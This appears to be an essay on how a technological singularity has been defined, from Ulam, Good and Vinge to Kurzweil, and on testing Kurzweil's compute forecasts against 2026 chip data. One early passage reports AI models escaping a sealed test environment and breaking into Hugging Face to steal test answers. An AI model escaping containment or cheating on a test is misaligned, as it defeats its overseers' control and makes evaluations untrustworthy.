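# Defining a technological singularity and testing the definition in advance

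## What people have meant by a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point, or short period, at which technology changes human life so fast or so deeply that earlier patterns stop holding. Most versions centre on artificial intelligence (AI), though some centre on the enhancement of human minds. The modern idea goes back to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965, and the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge described the idea under its present name in a 1993 essay. Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and futurist, brought it to general readers with a 2005 book. These writers did not all mean the same event, which became a practical problem in 2026, when leaders of AI companies began announcing that the singularity was near or had arrived.

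### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was the most cautious of them. On 20 May he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Elon Musk posted on X, "We are in the Singularity". Shivam sets out this sequence in *AI singularity explained* and says that the speakers used the same words but held different positions. On 25 July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

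The July remarks came just after OpenAI disclosed an accident during an internal test of hacking skill. Two of its models, running with deliberately reduced safeguards, escaped their sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Musk was replying to a post that mentioned the break-in.

Shivam collects the answers several researchers gave Business Insider about Altman's claim. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said he didn't believe it and thought Altman didn't either, since Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of his company's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville answered that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed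 with Altman. He took the break-in as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

Each answer relies on a different test. Russell looked at how much AI research is done by AI, and Barrat looked at control. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, considered the same break-in as Barrat. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that loss of control would be only part of a singularity, because the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and it had done neither. Jackson also disagrees with Barrat about whether control was lost, pointing out that OpenAI could still shut the models down. Even if Barrat were right about that, Jackson would not call the break-in a singularity, because his other two conditions would still be unmet.

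Even news reports of Altman's one sentence defined the singularity differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. A system could meet the first definition without meeting the other two.

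Altman's earlier account, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, does not help much. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". No date stands out on a smooth curve, so a person can declare at almost any time that the singularity is under way, and nothing that happens in the following year has to count as a refutation.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the people making the claim had defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tested the claim against several definitions. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, can still look ahead, and have not merged with AI through brain implants, which was how he summarised Kurzweil's definition. He also counted how many of the ten tasks from his earlier bet about AI as good as the best humans AI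 could do in July 2026, and found no more than two. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer description.

Marcus takes the right approach, but some of his arguments are stronger than others. Nobody disputes that the merger has not happened. His tally of tasks is his own count, and what it measures keeps changing. He mostly asserts that people can still foresee the future. He also cites employers who cut staff in favour of AI and then quietly rehired, which is decent evidence against an economic upheaval but little evidence about whether AI can design better AI.

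### The original statements

People often credit the word to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found modern computing. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam quoted von Neumann directly in the preceding sentence but paraphrased him in this one, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. Ulam mentioned neither machine intelligence nor a date in that sentence.

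Later writers disagree about where the term "singularity" comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces it to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, thinks it comes from black holes. The mathematical origin looks more likely for Ulam's 1958 use, because "essential singularity" was already a standard term in the theory of complex functions and he was writing for mathematicians. In that theory, it means a point near which a function swings wildly instead of approaching a single value or infinity. If Ulam meant the term in this technical sense, he was describing the failure of a pattern, and later writers added the idea of an infinitely steep growth curve.

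Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could presumably design something better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

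Two steps in Good's argument require more than his definition provides. First, the definition compares the machine with any single person, but large teams design advanced machines, so a machine could outdo every individual and still fall short of the team that built it. Second, one better machine leads to an explosion only if each generation makes the next improvement at least as easy to find as the last. That depends on how difficult the research is, which no definition can settle. Good also judged it more probable than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't.

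Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described the singularity as the point "where our old models must be discarded". He argued that it would come because greater-than-human minds would speed up progress, including progress in making still greater minds. He noted that von Neumann, who had also used the word, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

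Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that we could reasonably consider the users superhuman. Or biology might improve the natural human intellect. The last two would improve human minds directly, and the second includes people as components. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, or IA, and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human.

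Recent summaries tend to cover only the first of Vinge's routes to a singularity. In *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write that the term has a precise meaning, which they credit to Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, begins improving itself, and sets off an acceleration that people can neither predict nor control. This is a fair account of his first route but too narrow for the whole essay, which also allows for a singularity without independent machine intelligence.

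Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running faster, perhaps a million times faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever produce a human insight. Weak superhumanity can be measured in units of speed, but nobody has a comparable unit for the strong kind, which Vinge believed was the better guide to what would follow.

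### Three terms that the definitions share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across essentially all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ over which people (the average adult, or the best expert in each field) and which tasks, so two observers can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Most writers treat AGI as a milestone that could come before a singularity. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had in effect already arrived, but by August, according to The Week, he had dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". These statements are consistent if "AGI" and "the singularity" refer to different things.

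Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. That is well beyond AGI and similar to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on, so an enhanced human could qualify.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving its successor, which then does the same, with little or no human work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes its starting point as a system smart enough to develop its own successor. In practice the process comes in degrees, although Shivam considers it a threshold that one can in principle check, because a system either is doing it or is not. Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of the process, which he explicitly distinguished from an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider in 2026 that he saw only "first stirrings",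 since current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as an employee does. A yes-or-no test requires deciding how much human work may remain.

### Five families of definition

The definitions in circulation fall into five families, according to what each takes the decisive change to be.

The intelligence-expansion definition places the singularity at the point when human intelligence, joined to machines, has been multiplied by some very large factor. In the best-known version, Kurzweil predicts a billionfold multiplication by 2045. Vinge's route through human-computer interfaces leads to a similar expansion, though he gave no factor. The definition requires people themselves to change, so machines that surpassed people but left them as they are would not satisfy it.

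The capability definition is based only on what machines can do. The singularity, or a transition towards it, is the point at which machines can do a stated list of things at a stated level. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an extreme case, in which the list includes every intellectual activity and the level is that of the cleverest human. Marcus's ten tasks are a more modest list. Where the definition places the singularity depends heavily on who writes the list and when.

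Under the growth-rate definition, a singularity is a period in which some quantity grows faster than exponentially because each gain speeds the next. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals, but this definition requires the intervals to shrink. Altman's essay describes people as climbing a long arc of "exponential technological progress". If he meant "exponential" strictly, his gentle singularity does not meet this definition.

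The economic definition requires a lasting jump in economic growth far above its historical range. Its advantage is that statistical offices already measure output, but output may respond late. A laboratory could have a superintelligent machine for some time before it affected the national accounts. Marcus's point about rehiring applies to this definition, as does his remark that the "age of abundance" promised by Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has not come.

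Unpredictability definitions place the singularity at the point after which events cannot be foreseen by people living before it. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. These definitions are the hardest to use because people have always foreseen some things and missed others, so a definition needs to specify whose forecasts, about what, and how far ahead. Bostrom adds that people may be unable to tell from the inside that they have passed such a point.

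The families of definitions can apply separately or together. Eden, who directed the Sapience Project, a London think tank that had studied the question since 2009, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The acceleration may be in intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic growth or another quantity, depending on the account. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, which takes hours in some accounts and decades in others.

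Some uses of the word "singularity" lack one of the three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. Altman's smooth curve has no obvious discontinuity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, seeing one more step in a long cosmic series. The three components still describe a central tradition and make a useful checklist for a new claim.

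Eden also found that the shared components fit two very different events. Either software minds overtake humanity, or humans become superintelligent by merging with their technology. He labels this choice "AI or IA?" and blames the ambiguity for endless confusion. He also takes superintelligence to be the level at which traditional measures such as IQ stop being meaningful. If so, a definition that counts multiples of intelligence depends on a scale that stops being meaningful before the threshold.

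### From a definition to a test

A definition specifies what the event is. Observers also need a criterion, an observable condition that settles whether the event has happened. If the definition is recursive self-improvement, a criterion might be that a developer trains a new model with no human contribution to the research, and that the new model beats its predecessor on a test that outsiders chose beforehand. An indicator is weaker than a criterion and can be observed before the event. It is more likely to appear if the event is approaching than if it is not.

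People easily forget the second half of that condition. Shivam cites release dates that Forbes compiled: Claude Opus 4 followed Claude 3 Opus after 444 days, Anthropic's next frontier model came 186 days later, and the one after that came 73 days later. The shrinking gaps are consistent with acceleration, but competition between companies would also produce them, as would a habit of giving smaller upgrades new version numbers. If, for illustration, shrinking gaps were 90 per cent likely with a singularity approaching and 80 per cent likely without one, someone who thought the chance of an approaching singularity was 20 per cent should raise it to about 22 per cent. Much of the argument of July 2026 repeated this mistake, with people treating the Hugging Face break-in, at best an indicator, as though it settled the question.

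A definition that anyone can test must therefore specify four things in advance. The first is the quantity that is to change, such as human intelligence, a set of machine abilities or a growth rate. The second is a threshold, because people could apply "much smarter" or "very fast" to almost any year. The third is who will measure the quantity and how. This should preferably not be the company whose product is under test, because a developer that controls its own version numbers can shorten the gaps between them at will. The fourth is what would count against the claim, with a date by which the evidence is due.

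Vinge's essay was clearer than most later work about what would count against its prediction. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. He was less clear about how to measure greater-than-human intelligence. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already, in 1993, get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence, so by that measure amplified human intelligence had probably already arrived.

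## Kurzweil's definition and the calculation behind it

Kurzweil's version of the singularity is easier than most to check against records because he gives both a date and a quantity, computing power. Vinge gave a range of dates but no way to measure greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes a merger in which nanotechnology will connect the brain to simulated neurons running in the cloud. He writes that this will let us "augment ourselves with millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", and he expects it around 2045. He uses "singularity" to mean the resulting expansion of human intelligence and consciousness, which he thinks people today can hardly comprehend.

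Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor, borrowing from mathematics and physics only the idea of something people cannot grasp with their present intelligence. He does not expect any rate of change to become infinite, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. He also expects people to enlarge their minds fast enough to adapt, so the change would be incomprehensible only to people whose minds had not been enlarged. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) had already said that growth rates would stay finite and merely look vertical to "unenhanced biological humanity". Showing that infinite growth is impossible therefore does not refute his prediction.

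### The calculation of 2005

Kurzweil's 2005 book defines the singularity in general terms as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition contains no number. The date of 2045 comes from a separate comparison of computers with brains. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs that comparison step by step.

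Kurzweil first estimates the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second, or 10¹⁶ per brain if the world's population is rounded up to ten billion. He then forecasts that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy hardware that performs 10¹⁷ computations per second. The last input is the world's annual spending on computation, which was already more than $100 billion when he wrote and which he expected to rise to at least $1 trillion by 2030.

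If $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, a trillion dollars buys a billion (10⁹) times as much, or 10²⁶. One year's spending on new computers would then match the computing capacity of all humanity. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second by the mid-2040s, when the same yearly spending would buy 10³⁵.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
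| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New capacity produced in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil does not place the singularity in the early 2030s, when machines would match people, because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. This makes some sense, since a year's new machines would then roughly double the computation that brains now do, and the human population has itself doubled since the 1970s, which is not considered a singularity. A billionfold increase has no such precedent. The Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* quotes the 2005 book's description of the singularity as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

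Spending stays the same between the two dates, so nearly all the projected growth in computing power comes from the forecast fall in its price. A billionfold improvement is 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows about 15 years for them, so the computing power that a dollar buys must double every six months. Exponential growth at 2005 rates would be far too slow. The 2045 date therefore depends on Kurzweil's claim that computing often shows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

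### From machines produced to minds enlarged

In 2024 Kurzweil kept the date but changed the quantity it refers to. In the 2005 calculation he compared the computing capacity that industry would produce in a year with that of all human brains combined, which gave him the factor of a billion. In the 2024 definition he compares a person's enlarged mind with the brain they were born with, and the factor is in the millions.

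The two quantities need not rise together. Factories could turn out 10³⁵ computations per second of new hardware every year while nobody had a brain connection. The world would then have passed the 2005 threshold, but the 2024 event would not have begun. Conversely, if ten billion people each enlarged their minds a millionfold, their combined capacity would be 10³² computations per second, using the 2005 figure for the brain. That is a thousandth of the yearly output in the older calculation.

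Kurzweil's 2005 book already calls the singularity the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology. Smith, a blogger for *The Times of Israel*, quotes a line from it about expanding human intelligence "by a factor of trillions" through that merger. The online magazine Futurism, in an article from Kurzweil's time as a director of engineering at Google, quotes him as setting 2045 as the date when humans multiply their effective intelligence. His description of the event has therefore been fairly stable, but theptredicted multiple has changed. The 2005 book also forecasts that by the end of this century the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

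The prediction is hard to test because a billion, a trillion and a million are different thresholds, and the 2024 wording leaves open how many people have to merge before "we" have done so. On a literal reading of some sentences, one person with an implant would be enough, though Kurzweil clearly means most of humanity. He also treats multiplying computing power as the same thing as multiplying intelligence.

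### The stages before 2045

Kurzweil's schedule has two earlier stages that he does not count as a singularity. He expects an AI to pass a valid Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question a machine and several people by text cannot tell which is which. He first made this forecast in 1999 and later bet on it with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under strict rules. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he also gives 2029 as the date for AGI, which he describes as a computer that can do anything a human can do.

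Kurzweil points out that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to hide much of its ability, because instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. He thinks AI at that level will far surpass the best humans in most fields. Under many capability definitions, this would already be the singularity or close to it. Kurzweil places the singularity 16 years later because people themselves will not yet have changed.

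Kurzweil expects the link between brain and cloud in the 2030s. It would attach to the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, and add more layers to it. By the time this happens, he writes, the nonbiological parts of our minds will provide thousands of times more cognitive capacity than the biological parts. He told Science Friday that the experience would be like using a phone, except that thoughts would appear without the wait to type. He expects the nonbiological capacity to keep growing exponentially, reaching millions of times the biological capacity in 2045.

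Because more computing power has made AI more capable, the hardware curve gives some reason to expect a machine to pass the Turing test around a certain date, but much less reason to expect the brain link. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had used his chart of computing power per dollar for most of his predictions, but a chart of chip prices cannot show when surgeons or engineers will be able to connect billions of neurons safely. A 2024 TIME profile mentions a success and a failure of his method. In 1990 he correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player before 2000, which was largely a matter of computing power. He also forecast, wrongly, that speech-to-text would dominate writing by 2009, which depended on what people wanted to do with the technology.

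### Objections to the calculation

AI Impacts mainly objects that the threshold looks arbitrary. If the singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when yearly production reaches a billion times humanity, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. AI Impacts allows that the number might make sense as an upper bound on when something drastic should happen. Kurzweil's only direct answer is his point about profundity, which explains why he wants a factor much larger than one but not why he chose a billion.

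How much this matters depends on how fast computing improves. Raising or lowering the threshold a thousandfold moves it by ten doublings. If computing doubles every six months, as in the 2005 calculation, the predicted date moves by five years, and Kurzweil could fairly reply that this difference is too small to matter. If it doubles every 16 months, the date moves by more than 13 years. Slower growth therefore makes the prediction depend more on the threshold, which Kurzweil chose by judgement.

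AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil confuses a flow with a stock. He wants to compare all machine computation with all human computation, but he counts only the hardware produced in one year. The error has little effect on the result. AI Impacts suspects that one year's production and the total stock would be similar if hardware lasts only a few years. When production grows 2.5-fold each year, all the hardware ever made is only about 1.7 times the latest year's output, which is negligible beside a factor of a billion.

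Kurzweil's argument that nonbiological intelligence will be better than ours has a larger gap. He reasons that machines are more accurate and can run constantly at peak capacity, but AI Impacts replies that having some advantages does not make a machine better overall. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil adds that digital circuits are faster, running at several billion cycles per second while neurons run at several hundred. That is true, but speed alone does not settle the comparison. As he explains in the 2005 book, slow neurons manage so much because about a hundred trillion connections operate at the same time.

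The most serious objection is that the calculation covers only hardware, and a computer with the capacity of a brain does nothing intelligent without the right software. Kurzweil agrees, and wrote in 2005 that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, in which scientists would work out how it functions and copy the principles. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling about as quickly, and that working models followed soon after the data. He also answered "the criticism from software" in a chapter of replies to critics, with passages on programmers' productivity and faster algorithms.

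AI Impacts finds that this argument shows software improving fast in some sense, but doesn't include a comparison with the pace of hardware or an estimate of software's pace in years. Doubling the resolution of brain scans does not mean that understanding of the brain has doubled. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was among those who disputed that this understanding grows exponentially.

Kurzweil was right that software would not hold AI back for long. He thought so because he expected engineers to scan brains in ever finer detail and copy what they saw, but capable software did not come about that way. His 2024 book credits the breakthroughs to new algorithms and very large amounts of data, though he sees a likeness between deep learning and the neocortex.

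### The schedule against the figures for 2026

A first check uses Kurzweil's own data. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was finishing the 2024 book as it did when the 2005 book appeared. That is 13 or 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the rate he states. He told Science Friday that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest count. Combined with the 11,200-fold increase since 2005, these figures imply a doubling every 19 or 20 months between 1939 and 2005.

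Growth has sped up, as he expected, but only slightly. The 2005 schedule required a doubling about every 14 months until the early 2030s and then every six months. If the 16-month rate continues from 2023, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in about 2036 and 10²⁶ in about 2076. Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His chart shows steady exponential growth, but the calculation that produced the date also requires the doubling time to fall sharply.

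Independent figures give a similar answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. An operation on an 8-bit number, the format that AI systems now commonly use, counts as eight bit-operations, so $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to Kurzweil's latest figure. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in about 2042, or between 2038 and 2046 across the interval, and 10²⁶ only in the 2090s.

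These extrapolations rest on just 12 quarters of data. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also averages over everything sold, whereas Kurzweil charts the best machine available. The best value in Epoch AI's data, a Google chip priced at what Google pays its suppliers, is about two and a half times better than the average, and using it would bring the dates forward by a little over two years. Even the fastest recent growth, a doubling every year, is only half as fast as the calculation requires after the early 2030s.

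Total computing power has grown much faster than computing power per dollar because companies are spending so much more. Epoch AI measures the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to perform the same number of 8-bit operations. One H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, a fifth of what Kurzweil's 2005 figures imply for a brain. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and its *Data Insights* reports that capacity then grew 2.6 times in a year. That makes about 33 million by mid-2026, or 6.6 × 10²² operations per second.

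The 2005 estimate for all human brains is 10²⁶ calculations per second. All the AI chips sold so far have one 1,500th of that capacity, equivalent to between six and seven million brains. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), equivalent to about 300,000 brains. The 2005 calculation concerns yearly production, which for AI chips is about 4 × 10²² calculations per second, or one 2,500th of the estimate for all human brains.

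Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with some signs of slowing that are not statistically significant. If that growth continued, it would close the 2,500-fold shortfall and yearly production would match humanity in about 2035, only a little later than the early 2030s. However, Epoch AI's data show roughly $200 billion of spending on AI chips in 2025, and even if value for money keeps improving at 49 per cent a year, producing 10²⁶ in 2035 would cost well over $10 trillion a year, more than ten times what Kurzweil assumed. With his $1 trillion, the date would slip to the early 2040s.

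All these ratios depend on the estimate for the brain, which is much less certain than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Kurzweil's own statements about the brain differ by a factor of up to 10,000. He told Science Friday that he had figured on "about a trillion calculations per second" to achieve what human beings can do, which is 10¹², not 10¹⁶. He may have been speaking loosely, since he was describing a chart of calculations per second per dollar, and a trillion per dollar would give a $1,000 machine 10¹⁵. He may also have meant the computation needed to do what people do, which could be much less than the computation needed to imitate every neuron. The table shows how the answer changes with the estimate for the brain, with the population held at ten billion. The last row is hypothetical,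 for a brain that needs a hundred times more than Kurzweil assumed in 2005.

| Computations per second for one brain | Where the figure comes from | All human brains | AI chips sold by mid-2026, compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Kurzweil's 2024 remark, taken literally | 10²² | 6.6 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | The same remark, read as "per dollar", for $1,000 | 10²⁵ | 1/150 |
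| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's 2005 calculation | 10²⁶ | 1/1,500 |
| 10¹⁸ | Hypothetical | 10²⁸ | 1/150,000 |

By the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, the world passed the level Kurzweil forecast for the early 2030s before the middle of 2026, but by the highest it is still far below that level. Nobody can say whether his schedule is early or late without first settling how much computing power a brain has, and counting chips more carefully will not help with that.

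The count of chips leaves out phones, ordinary computers and some makers of AI chips, all of which Kurzweil's spending figure would cover. It also uses theoretical peak performance. The choice of unit matters too. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year that 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, since agents depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that when Epoch AI checked its index against a real model, one leading chip delivered only about half the predicted output. These corrections would change the count by a factor of two or so, perhaps more for the missing computers, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

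The 2024 definition requires less computation than the 2005 calculation did and is closer to what the trend can supply. Enlarging a brain of 10¹⁶ computations per second a millionfold takes 10²² computations per second for each person. At Kurzweil's 16-month rate, $1,000 would buy about 1.25 × 10¹⁹ in 2045, enough for a thousandfold enlargement, and the full millionfold would cost about $800,000 per person. If a brain needs only 10¹³, $1,000 would be enough for the millionfold enlargement. People could lower the cost further by sharing rented cloud capacity.

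Kurzweil's 2024 definition requires computing power to be connected to human brains. TIME reports that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, began human trials in January 2024, but early implant trials are very far from adding new layers of neocortex in the cloud. Until brains can be linked to the cloud in this way, the 33 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 add nothing to the quantity Kurzweil now defines. He has published no curve for progress on that link comparable to the one for chips.

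## Whether an expansion of human intelligence can be measured

If engineers built Kurzweil's link between brain and cloud, an observer would need some way to tell whether its users had become a million times more intelligent or had only gained a million times more computing power. Kurzweil treats these as the same thing. Other writers make the claim about intelligence directly. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the view he rejects as the claim that self-improving AI agents quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim also assumes that intelligence can be multiplied.

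### What a multiple requires

"A million times" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a zero that means "none". Length is measured on a ratio scale, so two metres is twice one metre, and it is still twice as long in feet. An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and 68 is not twice 50. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as finishing places in a race do, so the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by an hour.

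IQ is not a ratio scale, so dividing one score by another does not show how many times more intelligent one person is. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, which about one person in 44 reaches. If the test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 700. That is 1.4 times the average instead of 1.3 times, although the person's intelligence is the same. The scale also has an upper limit, because a score compares a person with other people. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest among eight billion people is about 195, and there is nobody with whom to compare a higher score.

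In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares two distances instead of using a multiple, so an interval scale would be enough to test it. But no existing test puts mice and humans on one scale with equal steps, so there is not yet a way to measure whether a system meets even this more modest definition.

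Computations per second do form a ratio scale, so 10²² is a million times 10¹⁶, but the scale does not measure what the extra computation achieves. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how language models' errors in predicting text shrink with more training. Their curve divides the error into a floor, which remains because text is partly unpredictable, and a remainder that training can reduce. According to the curve, ten times more training computation cuts that remainder by about 30 per cent. For a model as large as the one they trained to test their conclusions, the floor already makes up most of the error, so the total falls by only about 4 per cent. A millionfold increase, far outside anything they tested, would lower the total by about 11 per cent.

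Small falls in prediction error have accompanied large gains in what models can do, so it would be wrong to conclude that a millionfold increase in computation makes a model 11 per cent more intelligent. Developers have since found other kinds of training that help. How much performance improves with computation depends on which performance one measures, and there is no special reason to equate prediction error with intelligence. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster is not more intelligent in his sense. Some of Kurzweil's millionfold gain might be this kind of speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity.

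### A universal score

Two AI theorists tried to define intelligence so that every possible agent, human or machine, would have a number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, picture an agent that acts and an environment that answers with observations and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and earns a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, and an agent that guesses at random is right a third of the time. Legg and Hutter add up an agent's performance across all environments:

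Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, and 20 extra bits reduce it to about a millionth.

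The weights come from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that expect 10 to score higher. The score also gives sensible results for narrow machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others.

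Nobody can compute the score, because confirming that a program is the shortest one requires knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they offer a definition, not a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a test that gives agents a finite sample of environments.

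The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so someone has to choose a reference machine. This choice is a worse problem than computability. It hardly matters for K alone, because changing the machine alters K by no more than a constant, but it can greatly change the intelligence score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can bring any computable agent as close as they liked to the top score, and bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that the original measure ranks highest, as close as they liked to the bottom. One of their constructions gives heavy weight to an environment that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from one chosen way of behaving. They called the score, which Hutter had co-invented, "entirely subjective".

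Even if everyone agreed on a natural reference machine, the score probably could not increase a millionfold, because it cannot exceed AIXI's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score, though nearly all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments. If a person earns a tenth of the highest possible score, no agent can be more than ten times as intelligent by this measure. The coin game has a similar limit, since the best possible player of fair coins is right only 1.5 times as often as a random guesser.

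The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who gives up the razor needs another reason to count some environments more than others, because without weights there is no total score whose growth could be measured.

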